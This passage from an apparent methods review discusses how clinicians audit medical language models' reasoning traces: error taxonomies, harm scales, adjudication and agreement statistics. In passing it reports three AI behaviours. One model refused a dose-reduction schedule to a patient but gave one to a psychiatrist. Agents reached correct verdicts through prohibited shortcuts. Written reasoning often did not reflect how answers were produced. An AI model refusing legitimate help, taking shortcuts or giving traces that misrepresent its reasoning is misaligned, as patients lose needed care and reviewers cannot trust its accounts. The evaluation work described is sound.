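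Leaving uncertain steps out of an error rate amounts to assuming that they contain errors as often as the other steps. This is doubtful, since reviewers are most likely to be unsure about difficult claims. Comparisons between two models also become unreliable if one produces many more uncertain steps. In a check on grade-school arithmetic, Jiang and colleagues' judge marked 13.5% of the trained model's steps as uncertain, compared with 0.7% of the original's. The trained model's error rate was 4.6 percentage points higher than the original's with these steps left out, 3.1 points higher with them counted as correct and 15.9 points higher with them counted as errors.

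Clinicians may need the label less often. In the same audit, at least one of the two experts was uncertain about only 10 of 450 steps, although the sample excluded steps on which the judge model was uncertain. Reporting all three rates takes little effort and shows readers whether the choice matters.

### A taxonomy built from 37 wrong answers

Liu and colleagues set aside the faulty questions, which left 37 that o1 had missed. They sorted these errors by the part of clinical work that went wrong.

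| Category | o1's failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis | 11 | In a case of lung cancer, the model stressed the man's asbestos exposure and neglected his weight loss, anaemia and heavy smoking |
| Therapeutic decisions | 11 | For tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells spill their contents into the blood, it focused on an additional drug and neglected intravenous fluids, the main treatment |
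| Diagnostic reasoning | 9 | After a brief stroke-like attack and a normal brain scan, it chose heparin when the next step was a scan of the blood vessels |
| Foundational principles | 6 | It failed to recognise that a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true |

Two researchers, one of them a physician, developed the categories from the traces. Each read the same five traces alone and noted the errors. They then met, agreed on a written coding guide and moved on to five more, continuing until they had covered all 37. This method keeps the categories close to the model's actual errors, which a ready-made list of human errors might not fit.

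However, the researchers drew both the categories and the counts from the same traces, so the counts don't test the categories. They also classified the 64 wrong answers that three other models gave to these questions, and all of them fit the categories. This shows that the scheme works for more than one model, but only on questions that o1 had failed. A better test would be to give two new clinicians the coding guide and a new set of questions, and see whether they choose the same labels.

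The sample is also too small to rank the categories. Information synthesis accounts for 30% of o1's failures (95% confidence interval 17% to 46%) and foundational principles for 16% (8% to 31%). The differences between models, which Liu and colleagues suggest reflect distinct error profiles, could easily be due to chance. A simple chi-squared test on their counts for the four categories and four models gives a p-value of about 0.9.

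Another weakness is that the boundaries between categories are unclear. Premature closure means settling too quickly on a diagnosis or a treatment plan, but the taxonomy lists it only under therapeutic decisions. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) puts premature decisions under reasoning errors, and notes that the field has no single accepted taxonomy and that existing error types overlap. Giving heparin is a treatment, but Liu and colleagues classify giving it too early as a diagnostic reasoning error because the model hadn't finished the tests. If another team moved all four of o1's errors of this type to therapeutic decisions, the treatment count would rise from 11 to 15 and the diagnosis count would fall from 9 to 5.

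The categories overlap because some name a clinical task, such as treatment, and others name a fault, such as giving a detail too much weight. Reviewers can avoid this by using one code for the kind of error and another for the decision point it affects. They can then record premature closure at any decision point. Each of o1's wrong answers also got only one label, although a long trace may contain several unrelated errors, so reviewers should be free to use more than one.

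Some researchers classify errors by the cognitive bias that seems to have caused them. The physician's newsletter AI-Rx describes a Mayo Clinic study of cancer notes in which GPT-4 made reasoning errors in 23% of its interpretations, most often confirmation bias and anchoring. Doctors learn these terms in training and find them easy to use. But naming a bias makes a claim about how the model reached its answer, which a reviewer can't see in the text. It is safer to record what the trace contains, for instance that the model never reconsidered its first diagnosis.

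### First errors and their consequences

One mistake can lead to several other errors. In a case from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, the patient was taking co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic, and valaciclovir, an antiviral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly inferred that the patient had a weakened immune system, but wrongly assumed that HIV was the cause. The patient was HIV-negative and took the drugs to prevent infections after a transplant. Because of this assumption, the model misidentified a dark lump on the ankle as Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. It also attributed the patient's low blood counts and low sodium to HIV, and it missed the real diagnosis, a relapsed lymphoma.

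To tell an originating error from a consequence, the reviewer can assume that everything before the step is true and ask whether the step would then be reasonable. If the patient did have HIV, it would be reasonable to suspect Kaposi sarcoma, so that step is a consequence. But HIV also raises the risk of lymphoma, so the model should have considered lymphoma even if the patient had HIV, as it wrongly assumed. The reviewer should therefore record two originating errors, the HIV assumption and the failure to consider lymphoma.

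This distinction changes the error rate. Suppose the trace had ten steps and four were false, namely the HIV assumption and three of its consequences. The step-error rate would be 40%, but only 10% of the steps would contain an originating error. The higher figure measures how much false text a reader would encounter, and the lower one measures how often the model introduced a new mistake. Consequences of earlier errors may also partly explain why Jiang and colleagues found far more errors near the end of traces than at the beginning.

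The first error in a model's reasoning does not always cause the wrong answer. A model may misstate a fact about one option early on, reject that option anyway, and later make an unrelated error that leads to the wrong answer. In such cases, the reviewer should mark both the first error and the decisive one, which is the earliest error whose correction changes the answer.

Finding the first error can be hard even when someone has planted it. For one part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues asked science experts for flawed solutions in which the first error was unambiguous. A model given both the correct and the flawed solution agreed with the experts on where the first error was in only 74% of 191 cases.

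### Grading harm separately

Reviewers need a separate grade for harm, based on what could happen if someone acted on the reasoning, because a trace can be dangerous even when every step in it is true. The mistake about hexokinase is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a patient could lose a leg if a doctor delayed heparin.

A four-point severity scale is often enough. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which clinicians had graded omissions from chatbot answers as mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening. They counted an answer as complete if its omissions were at most mild, because mild ones require no action. A threshold like this is necessary because a reviewer can always think of something else an answer might have mentioned. Under their definition, an omission matters if it could lead a patient to make an unsafe decision or delay necessary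 care.

Omissions may well cause most of the serious harm. In the NOHARM test, Wu and colleagues found that following AI systems' advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and that more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. The study scored recommendations, not reasoning traces, but it suggests that a reviewer who looks only for false sentences would miss most of the severe errors.

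*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) uses two scales, one from 0 to 4 for harm by omission and one from 0 to 3 for harmful statements. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. The patient asks how to reduce the dose safely, since stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus warned of the danger and suggested where to get a prescription, but refused to give a dose-reduction schedule. Its five answers averaged 2 for omission. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, the model gave a schedule and averaged 0.2.

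The wording of a harm scale can lead even doctors to overlook omissions. A language model following a detailed protocol written by a physician found some omission harm in 551 answers. A second model, using a shorter rubric, gave 477 of these a zero. When two physicians applied the shorter rubric to 100 answers, they agreed with the second model about as well as with each other, or better. Gringras blames the rubric, which gives at most 1 point to a refusal that refers the patient to help they can use. The 477 answers were not necessarily harmful, since both graders were language models. Still, an organiser should try a new scale on a few answers with known omissions before using it in a review.

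### Confirming a label

A single clinician's label is only one opinion. In Moëll and colleagues' study, one clinician reviewed all seven errors, and the published results are inconsistent about a patient whose skin flushed after she took niacin for her cholesterol. According to the text, the model recognised that niacin caused the flushing, but according to the summary table, its main flaw was ignoring the link in time between the two. A second reader would probably have caught this contradiction.

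A more reliable procedure has six steps:

1. The first reviewer marks the step, the kind of error and the possible harm. The reviewer also writes down a reason and cites a source, such as a guideline with its edition or the line of the case that the step contradicts.
2. A second reviewer labels the trace without seeing the first reviewer's labels. To save time, the organiser can send only some of the steps, but should include unmarked ones so that the second reviewer can't guess which steps the first one marked.
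3. The organiser compares the reasons as well as the labels. If both reviewers reject a step for different reasons, neither reason has been confirmed.
4. Where they disagree, the reviewers read each other's reasons and sources and can change their labels. The organiser keeps the originals.
5. A third clinician from the relevant specialty settles the remaining disagreements after reading both arguments without the reviewers' names.
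6. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the organiser records the step as unresolved, keeps both arguments and reports the number of such steps.

The surgical part of CELS, another dataset in *FindTheFlaws*, shows how much the rule for confirming errors can affect the result. Recchia and colleagues had two OpenAI models from 2023 argue for both possible answers to 55 questions, producing 220 arguments with 2,383 sentences. A surgical resident and a British general practitioner marked every sentence that seemed illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously flawed, and explained why. Both marked 598 sentences, neither marked 1,306, and only one marked the other 479, which the researchers labelled ambiguous.

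| Rule | Calculation | Share of sentences with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers must mark the sentence | 598 / 2,383 | 25% |
| Leave out the ambiguous sentences | 598 / 1,904 | 31% |
| Average the two reviewers' separate rates | (598 + 479 / 2) / 2,383 | 35% |
| One reviewer is enough | 1,077 / 2,383 | 45% |

The same labels give figures from 25% to 45%, depending on the rule. The strict rule suits a dataset of confirmed errors because it keeps out a single reviewer's mistaken labels. The loose rule is better for a safety check, where missing a dangerous sentence is worse than reading a harmless one twice. None of the four figures estimates how often these models err in ordinary use, because half of the arguments were written to defend the wrong answer.

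Recchia and colleagues left out the ambiguous sentences when they tested other models on this dataset. This gives cleaner labels but probably an easier test, because the clinicians disagreed about the excluded sentences. Some of these may contain errors that only a surgeon would notice, and others may reflect differences between American and British practice. Adjudication could distinguish the two. For the legal questions in CELS, the researchers used three attorneys and counted a sentence as flawed if at least two of them marked it. A majority vote is quicker than adjudication, but it doesn't explain why the third attorney disagreed.

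### Spotting an error and naming it

Two reviewers can both judge an answer to be bad but for different reasons, so recording only their verdicts can overstate how much they agree. DeLucia and colleagues collected 8,725 instances in which a judge model and a clinician both found a chatbot's answer incomplete. Another model compared their reasons and found that the judge had identified the clinician's concern in only 24.6% of instances. In 30.2%, their concerns were entirely different. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's concern was the lack of a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was the lack of a list of symptoms and conditions that make exercise unsafe.

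Spotting a wrong answer is easier than naming the error behind it. A reviewer can work out the answer, or look it up in the key, and reject the model's answer without reading the trace. Even guessing will be right about half the time if half of the answers are wrong. To name the error, the reviewer has to find the faulty step and explain what is wrong with it. Recchia and colleagues tested models on both tasks with difficult science questions. GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the error. Clinicians also find naming errors harder than spotting them.

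The difference matters when someone uses the review to improve a model. Suppose a reviewer of the trace about the woman with bacteria in her urine identified only the missing warning about lisinopril. If a developer corrected only that error, the model would recommend a safer antibiotic, even though the patient doesn't need an antibiotic.

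## Correct answers reached through faulty reasoning

To find out how often a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, reviewers have to confirm which steps are wrong, then score the answer and the reasoning of each case together. Reporting accuracy and the step-error rate separately isn't enough, because most of the errors could be in traces that end in wrong answers.

### Joint scores

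A conditional error rate covers only the cases with correct answers, and gives the share of those cases, or of their steps, that contain an error. Savage and colleagues' finding that 18% of GPT-4's right answers came with false logic is a rate of this kind. A joint accuracy instead credits a case only if the answer is correct and the reasoning is sound:

$\text{joint accuracy} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - f)$,

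where $f$ is the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning. A model that gets 80% of questions right, with faulty reasoning behind a quarter of those answers, has a joint accuracy of 60%. The conditional rate is useful to someone who already has a correct answer and wonders whether to believe the explanation. Joint accuracy is better for choosing between models, because a model that gets only the easiest questions right can have a low conditional rate.

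Combining marks for the answer and the reasoning into one score hides correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) uses an 18-point scale, with 15 points for reasoning and 3 for the final diagnosis. A response can score 15 points with perfect reasoning and a wrong diagnosis, or with the right diagnosis and several flaws in its reasoning.

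Joint scores also depend on what counts as sound reasoning. If a single false step disqualifies a trace, a model can lose credit just by writing more. The rubric by Rieff and colleagues is less strict. It counts a correct answer supported by faulty reasoning as a risk of harm, but treats a mistaken line of reasoning that the model later corrects as less serious. In *MERLIN-DDx* (2026), two clinicians compare a model's explanation with the patient's admission note and pass it only if the note supports the stated facts and those facts support the diagnosis.

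### Prohibited shortcuts in hospital records

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that search hospital records to answer audit questions, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has 25 types of question with 30 cases each. The possible answers are yes, no, missing data and medically ambiguous evidence.

Clinicians listed the required checks and prohibited shortcuts for each type of question. One prohibited shortcut is treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. Under defect-free accuracy, a verdict counts only if it is correct and the agent took no prohibited shortcut. A judge model looks for the shortcuts in the agent's report and action log, so the score doesn't depend on reasoning the agent never shows.

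The 16 systems got between 65.3% and 76.1% of the verdicts right. Their defect-free accuracy was 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower, and ranking them by it changed their order.

| System | Accuracy (rank) | Defect-free accuracy (rank) | Correct verdicts with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% (1) | 71.3% (1) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% (2) | 70.0% (2) | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% (5) | 67.5% (3) | 8% |
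| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% (7) | 57.9% (12) | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% (12) | 60.8% (7) | 9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna swapped places in the ranking when their reasoning was graded as well as their accuracy. The more accurate of the two took a shortcut in a fifth of its correct verdicts. GPT-5.5's score fell the least, but GPT-5.5 was also the judge. Chatrath and colleagues also had a panel of five judge models grade the reasoning process, and the choice of judge made no significant difference to the overall scores.

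Defect-free accuracy does not penalise a system for omitting required checks. In one case, a patient with cirrhosis came to hospital with confusion caused by liver failure and with fluid in the abdomen. Nobody had sampled the fluid to test for infection, so the correct verdict was that data were missing. Thirteen systems answered yes or no anyway, and seven of them said there was no infection. Three systems gave the correct verdict but completed none of the five required checks. Defect-free accuracy still counts them as successes because they took no prohibited shortcut. The step-error rate also ignores omissions, so an organiser should report how many of the required checks each system made alongside these measures.

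GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the opposite way. It was the only system to point out that doctors had not investigated an important possibility, but it still answered no.

### A trained model with better answers and worse steps

Ordinary training can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning worse. Jiang and colleagues studied distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger model's written reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, with two traces for each of 10,178 MedQA questions, and kept only traces that ended in the right answer. When DeepSeek-V3.2 repeatedly got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked it to reason towards that answer. This produced 4.3% of the traces.

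Training raised the small model's score on the MedQA test from 74.7% to 84.1%, taking its most common answer from 64 attempts at each question. On single attempts, the score rose less, from 72.9% to 76.3%. The trained model's confidence also matched its accuracy better, which developers usually take as a good sign.

But its reasoning had more errors. The main judge model, Kimi-K2.6, checked one trace per question, and the pooled step-error rate rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The rate rose by an average of 16.1 percentage points per question (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 17.7). Two clinical experts then labelled 450 steps without seeing the judge model's verdicts or knowing which model wrote each step.

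| Who labelled the steps | Teacher | Small model before training | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.3% | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Expert 1 | 4.4% | 22.8% | 35.8% |
| Expert 2 | 8.3% | 23.7% | 36.6% |

Both experts found a rise of about 13 points. They considered 87% to 96% of the small model's steps that they labelled as errors to be medically false or clinically critical, depending on the expert and the version of the model.

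On the 784 questions in the audited traces that the model answered correctly both before and after training, the step-error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, so wrong answers don't explain the overall rise. The trained model writes fewer steps, so the number of false steps per trace grew proportionally less, from about 1.8 to 2.3.

Keeping only the traces in which the trained model answered correctly would lower its step-error rate from 50.3% to just 40.5%.

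The 64 answers to each question help explain how the score could rise while the reasoning got worse. Training changed the most common answer from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the right option was already the original model's second most common answer, so a small shift in preference among the few options could be enough to change the most common answer. Taking the most common answer doesn't check the dozens of medical claims in the trace. The trained model seems to have learned to write like its teacher without learning all the medicine needed to get those claims right.

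Readers also can't rely on hedged wording to alert them to faulty reasoning. In both versions of the model, steps with words like "may" or "probably" were about 24 percentage points more likely to contain an error than steps without them. But the trained model used such words about as often as before, so its traces looked no less certain.

### Which explanations the audit rules out

To test whether the trained model's style had affected the judge's ratings, Jiang and colleagues had a model rewrite the original model's steps as smooth prose and the trained model's steps as numbered outlines. The gap was still 18.6 points. It also remained when they divided the traces into steps differently, and when they hid the answer key from the judge, which then found errors in 28.8% of the original model's steps and 46.2% of the trained model's.

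Traces that the teacher wrote when it already knew the answer made up 4.3% of the training data but caused about a quarter of the damage. When the researchers trained the model without them, the average rise on 500 questions fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points. This is a good reason not to show a teacher the answer.

They also trained other small models on the same teacher's traces and tested each on 500 questions, using one trace per question.

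| Small model | Right answers, before and after | Steps with an error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6%, 74.4% | 29.7%, 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6%, 80.8% | 31.5%, 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8%, 84.2% | 22.8%, 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8%, 73.6% | 31.2%, 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6%, 67.6% | 56.5%, 49.1% |

The two larger Qwen models also got worse, but by less. Mistral-7B improved in both its answers and its steps, probably because it started with so little medical knowledge that training on the traces added some. Its steps may have improved less than they appear to have, though, because the judge was uncertain about 14.9% of them after training, compared with 0.1% before. If all those uncertain steps contained errors, the model's error rate would have stayed at about 57%.

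The effect may not extend far beyond medicine. On a school science test, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, the error rate barely changed, from 9.2% before training to 8.6% after. In medicine, the rise is well supported, because the error rate rose under every judge model that Jiang and colleagues used. Its size is uncertain, because judges differ widely in how many errors they find, and the pooled rise ranged from 7.7 to 19.8 points. The estimate that half of the steps are wrong comes from one judge.

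### Physicians who found the reasoning mostly sound

Another physician review was much more favourable. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, trained a small model to diagnose rare diseases by questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and consulting specialists. The model got 37.1% of 2,500 test cases right. Two senior physicians reviewed 200 cases in which an automatic grader had accepted the diagnosis, and rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 on three scales.

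The model scored at least 4 for interpreting findings correctly in 79% of these cases, and for using evidence and revising its diagnosis in 72%. In 83%, it scored at least 4 for grounding, meaning that it had received the findings it cited. It scored at least 4 on all three scales in 67% of cases, and 1 or 2 on at least one scale in 9%.

These results are compatible with the distillation audit, partly because the physicians rated whole consultations instead of single steps. If 22% of steps are wrong and the errors are independent, only about 18% of seven-step traces have no errors, but a physician might still give many of the others a 4. The scales also measure different things, since a model can report a patient's test results accurately and still make a false claim about the disease. The physicians also saw the reference diagnosis, and knowing that the model had got the case right may have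 made them more lenient.

The training differed too. The distilled model learned to imitate text, while Zhan and colleagues rewarded their model for gathering evidence before a diagnosis. In cases with images, the reward was

$R = d\,(0.10 + 0.90\sqrt{c})$,

where $d$ is the credit for the diagnosis and $c$ is the share of the available specialist reports on those images that the model obtained. A fully correct diagnosis earned 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1 with all of them. This probably discouraged guessing, but the published ratings cover only one model and so can't show how much the reward helped. The reward also didn't check whether the model understood the reports, and the physicians' lowest ratings were for using evidence.

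Zhan and colleagues also report a joint score, which counts a correct diagnosis only if the model had obtained at least half of the available test findings. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than their model (37.9% against 37.1%) but had a lower joint score (25.7% against 32.5%). The joint score favours a model trained to collect reports, and a good doctor may need only one decisive test, so the physicians' ratings are better evidence about the reasoning. If the 200 cases are typical, their model reached the right diagnosis with good ratings on all three scales in about 25% of all cases ($0.371 \times 0.67$).

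### When the patient changes and the trace doesn't

None of these reviews shows whether the written reasoning produced the answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* by editing medical questions and rerunning the models. They swapped "mild" with "severe" or "acute" with "chronic", turned "reports" into "does not report", or changed the patient's age or sex. They then recorded whether the new written reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. The table gives the results for 10,615 edited questions and 11 models.

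| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In about 73% of cases, neither the reasoning trace nor the answer reflected the researchers' change to the question. One original question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

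The 73% is not an error rate, because the edits changed clinically meaningful facts but seldom decisive ones. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and the evidence against the models is that their reasoning traces left out the change. That evidence is ambiguous, because a doctor may also notice a patient's age and not mention it when it makes no difference. The researchers first searched the traces for the new words. When they had another model judge whether each trace used the new information in any wording, the figure was similar, at 74.3%, so paraphrasing doesn't explain the result.

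Other tests by Xu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They cut reasoning traces short, deleted or reordered steps, and changed numbers, then had the models continue from the damaged text. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. However, the models could still see the question, so they could have solved it afresh. When the researchers also asked nine models to answer without any reasoning, accuracy was about the same, with a median difference of 0.4 points.

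The 73% comes from small, older open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because the researchers had no traces from the closed models they tested. Results ranged from 25.6% for Meditron-7B to 95.9% for BioMistral-7B, whose traces were only about 21 words long. More than half the time, Meditron's answer changed without its trace mentioning the edit, so its low figure doesn't indicate better reasoning. Newer and larger models may do better, but someone would have to test them.

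A clinician who approved the original mountain sickness trace was right to do so, because the trace described the condition and the drug correctly. But that approval gives little assurance that the model would account for the difference if the next patient had the chronic form, so the clinician would have to check the new trace against that patient's case.

Cases where the answer changes without explanation are more worrying, because the reader can't tell from the trace why it changed. The two clinicians reviewed 75 edited questions on which a model had changed its answer, and both considered the change harmful in 10 of them. In one, a model no longer classed a patient with signs of sepsis as urgent after an edit to the patient's age or sex.

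Evaluators can get clearer evidence of faulty reasoning by editing a case so that its right answer changes, because a model that repeats its first answer will then be wrong. Giving credit only when both answers are right also guards against lucky guesses. *MamaReason* (2026) scored 217 pairs of original and altered cases. In one setup, the model got 82.9% of the original cases and 73.3% of the altered ones right, but got both right in only 63.6% of the pairs.

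### Whether false text matters if the model didn't use it

Some people would conclude that a model's reasoning trace is worth reviewing only if it is faithful, meaning that the model used it to produce the answer. If it didn't use the trace, correcting a false step won't improve the next answer, and a convincing explanation may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

Jiang and colleagues disagree, because false text can harm readers whatever produced it. If a trace contains the false claim that heparin is unnecessary for a blocked leg artery, a junior doctor may believe it, and the patient could be harmed whether or not the model used that sentence to choose its answer. Xu and colleagues make a narrower claim than their title might suggest. They use "decorative" to mean that the text doesn't determine the answer, so a decorative trace may still help a reader check the answer,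 as long as its content is true.

The argument about harm is the stronger one for any trace that people will read. Faithfulness affects what a good review proves about the model, but it doesn't make a false statement safe. More faithful reasoning may not be more accurate, either. Jiang and colleagues measured the probability their small model assigned to its eventual answer before it had written any reasoning. The average fell from 0.75 before training to 0.64 after, so the trained model was less settled on its answer at the outset, even though its reasoning was less accurate.

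The amount of step-by-step review a hospital needs depends on how it uses the model. If staff see only the answers, the hospital will learn more from testing the model on edited cases than from reviewing its hidden reasoning traces. If staff read the traces, clinicians need to check the steps even when tests suggest that the steps don't affect the model's answers.

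## How far clinicians agree and how many errors they miss

Clinicians who check the steps of a trace will get some of their labels wrong. Most published reviews address this by reporting how often the reviewers agreed, which requires only the labels. Measuring how many errors the reviewers missed is harder, because someone must already know where the errors are.

### Kappa when errors are rare

Kappa compares the agreement that reviewers reached with the agreement that chance would produce:

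$\kappa = \dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$,

where $p_o$ is the share of steps to which both gave the same label, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each reviewer handed out labels at random, but at their own usual rates. Suppose two reviewers label 100 steps.

| | Reviewer B: correct | Reviewer B: error |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: correct | 88 | 5 |
| Reviewer A: error | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 steps, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Each marks 93 steps as correct and 7 as errors, so chance alone would give

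$p_e = 0.93^2 + 0.07^2 = 0.87$.

Kappa is therefore about 0.23, which seems low for two people who agree 90% of the time. If errors had been common, and the two had agreed on 45 "correct" labels and 45 "error" labels with the same 10 disagreements, kappa would have been 0.80.

AC1, a coefficient from the statistician Kilem Gwet, avoids this drop. It uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of steps that the reviewers mark as errors. Here $\pi$ is 0.07, so chance agreement is only 0.13, and AC1 is about 0.89.

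Reporting only AC1, the higher figure, can hide serious disagreement about which steps contain errors. At least one reviewer marked an error in 12 of the steps, but both did so in only 2. If they had agreed on no errors, with 90 joint "correct" labels and 10 disagreements, AC1 would still be 0.89, while kappa would fall to −0.05. The low kappa is a poor guide to how often these reviewers agree, but it indicates that they are finding different errors.

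The organiser should publish the four counts in the table, because readers can work out any coefficient from them. It also helps to report agreement on errors and on correct steps separately. Agreement on errors is twice the number of steps that both reviewers labelled "error", divided by the total number of "error" labels they gave, or 4 out of 14 (29%). The same calculation for correct steps gives 176 out of 186 (95%). The organiser should also give a confidence interval for kappa. With 100 steps, the interval here runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, and it is wider if the steps come from only a few traces.

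Errors can be much rarer than in this example. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of clinical notes written by language models, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the original data, in 1.47%. For two reviewers who each marked errors at that rate, kappa would be 0.65 if they agreed on 99% of sentences and 0.31 if they agreed on 98%.

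Kappa has a similar weakness on rating scales when nearly all the scores are high. The two physicians who rated fertility reasoning for Liu and colleagues gave mostly 4s and 5s out of 5. The researchers therefore treated kappa as secondary and emphasised how often the two scores were within one point of each other (88% to 100% of the time). But two reviewers choosing randomly between 4 and 5 would always be within one point. For such ratings, a table of how often each pair of scores occurred is more informative than either figure.

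### Agreement by task

Recent studies report very different levels of agreement, partly because the clinicians in them judged different things. In *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), five clinicians rated the reasoning behind a model's predictions of which patients would die in hospital or return within 30 days. They gave separate scores for accuracy and safety, for reasoning and completeness, and for clarity and clinical usefulness. Agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers.

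In *Intelligence without intuition*, Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026) asked five Austrian physiotherapists to rate three models' reasoning about low-back pain. All five taught physiotherapy and had more than five years' experience, but they hardly agreed with each other. In *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations*, medical teachers agreed more closely when they rated practical exam exercises, half of which GPT-4o had written.

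The table also includes the kidney study by Yano and colleagues. ICC stands for intraclass correlation.

| Study | What the reviewers judged | Reviewers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | Whether a sentence about surgery is flawed | 2 | Kappa 0.58 |
| Recchia and colleagues | The best of five answers to a hard MedQA question | 2 | Kappa 0.51 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy and safety | 5 | Fleiss' kappa 0.41 to 0.79 |
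| Zhu and colleagues | Reasoning and completeness | 5 | Fleiss' kappa 0.26 to 0.67 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Clarity and clinical usefulness | 5 | Fleiss' kappa 0.35 to 0.66 |
| *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations* | Quality of practical exam exercises | Several teachers | ICC 0.65 |
| Yano and colleagues | Quality of each step in kidney cases | 4 | ICC 0.36 |
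| Knauer and colleagues | Correctness | 5 | ICC 0.24 |
| Knauer and colleagues | Usefulness | 5 | ICC 0.09 |
| Knauer and colleagues | Conceptual reasoning | 5 | ICC 0.00 |

The coefficients measure slightly different things, so small differences between rows mean little. Within a study, agreement tends to be higher on accuracy than on broader qualities. In *ClinicRealm*, the average kappa across four prediction tasks was 0.63 for accuracy and safety, 0.50 for clarity and usefulness, and 0.46 for reasoning and completeness. In one task, however, kappa was lower for accuracy (0.41) than for reasoning (0.67).

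Facts are easier to agree on because reviewers can look them up. In the invented trace about the woman with bacteria in her urine, any two clinicians can confirm from the case that both cultures grew *Enterobacter*. If they rate the whole trace from 1 to 5, they may notice the same things but weigh them differently. One may give it a 2 because it ends in an unnecessary antibiotic, and the other a 3 because four of its five steps are true. Knauer and colleagues gave their most explicit instructions for conceptual reasoning but found no agreement on it, so detailed instructions alone may not solve the problem. They suggest that the disagreement may come partly from physiotherapists' differing views on how to manage back pain.

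Another reason is that many overall scores are bunched together. The physiotherapists' median scores were all 8 or 9 out of 10, which left few real differences between the models' answers to agree on. The exam exercises differed more, since the teachers considered all five human-written ones ready to use but only one of GPT-4o's. In *ClinicRealm*, the lowest kappa came from a task where most scores were close to 4, while clinicians agreed fairly well (0.55 to 0.72) on the task with the widest spread of scores.

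Readers should also check whether an ICC describes one reviewer's ratings or the average of several reviewers' ratings. Knauer and colleagues' overall ICC of 0.12 is for the average of five physiotherapists' ratings. By the standard conversion, the ICC for a single physiotherapist would be about 0.03.

### Reviewers can agree and be wrong

Agreement between reviewers shows whether another similar reviewer would probably give the same label, but it doesn't show whether the label is right. Two reviewers who don't know that trimethoprim can raise potassium will agree on a trace that leaves out the warning, because both will miss the omission.

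On the 319 hard MedQA questions in *FindTheFlaws*, the two clinicians agreed with each other most often when both were wrong according to the answer key. They chose the same answer on 61% of all the questions, but on only 52% of the 222 that Recchia and colleagues kept as reliable. They therefore agreed on about 79 (81%) of the 97 questions the researchers set aside, which were those where neither clinician chose the answer in the key. Part of this gap arises because the reliable group includes every question that only one clinician got right, and the two necessarily disagreed on those. Some of the key's answers to the 97 questions may well be wrong, but the agreement figure can't show which ones.

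### How many flawed answers clinicians caught

To measure accuracy, Recchia and colleagues asked outside clinicians to each judge GPT-4's long answer to one of these hard questions. On the 222 reliable questions, the clinicians recognised 71 of the 160 flawed answers (44%) and 57 of the 62 correct ones (92%). Only 39% of the 146 answers they approved were correct. The clinicians' judgements were right 58% of the time, whereas someone who rejected every answer without reading it would have been right 72% of the time.

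Reviewers did worse when they had to say what was wrong. For 34% of 125 flawed answers (95% confidence interval 26% to 43%), they named the same flaw as the reference clinician. A judge model compared each reviewer's description with a single reference clinician's, so a reviewer who found a different but genuine flaw would have got no credit.

The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the low detection rate, since a doctor who doesn't know the answer has little reason to reject a fluent argument for the wrong one. The researchers picked mostly questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and the outside clinicians chose the answer recorded as correct only about 54% of the time.

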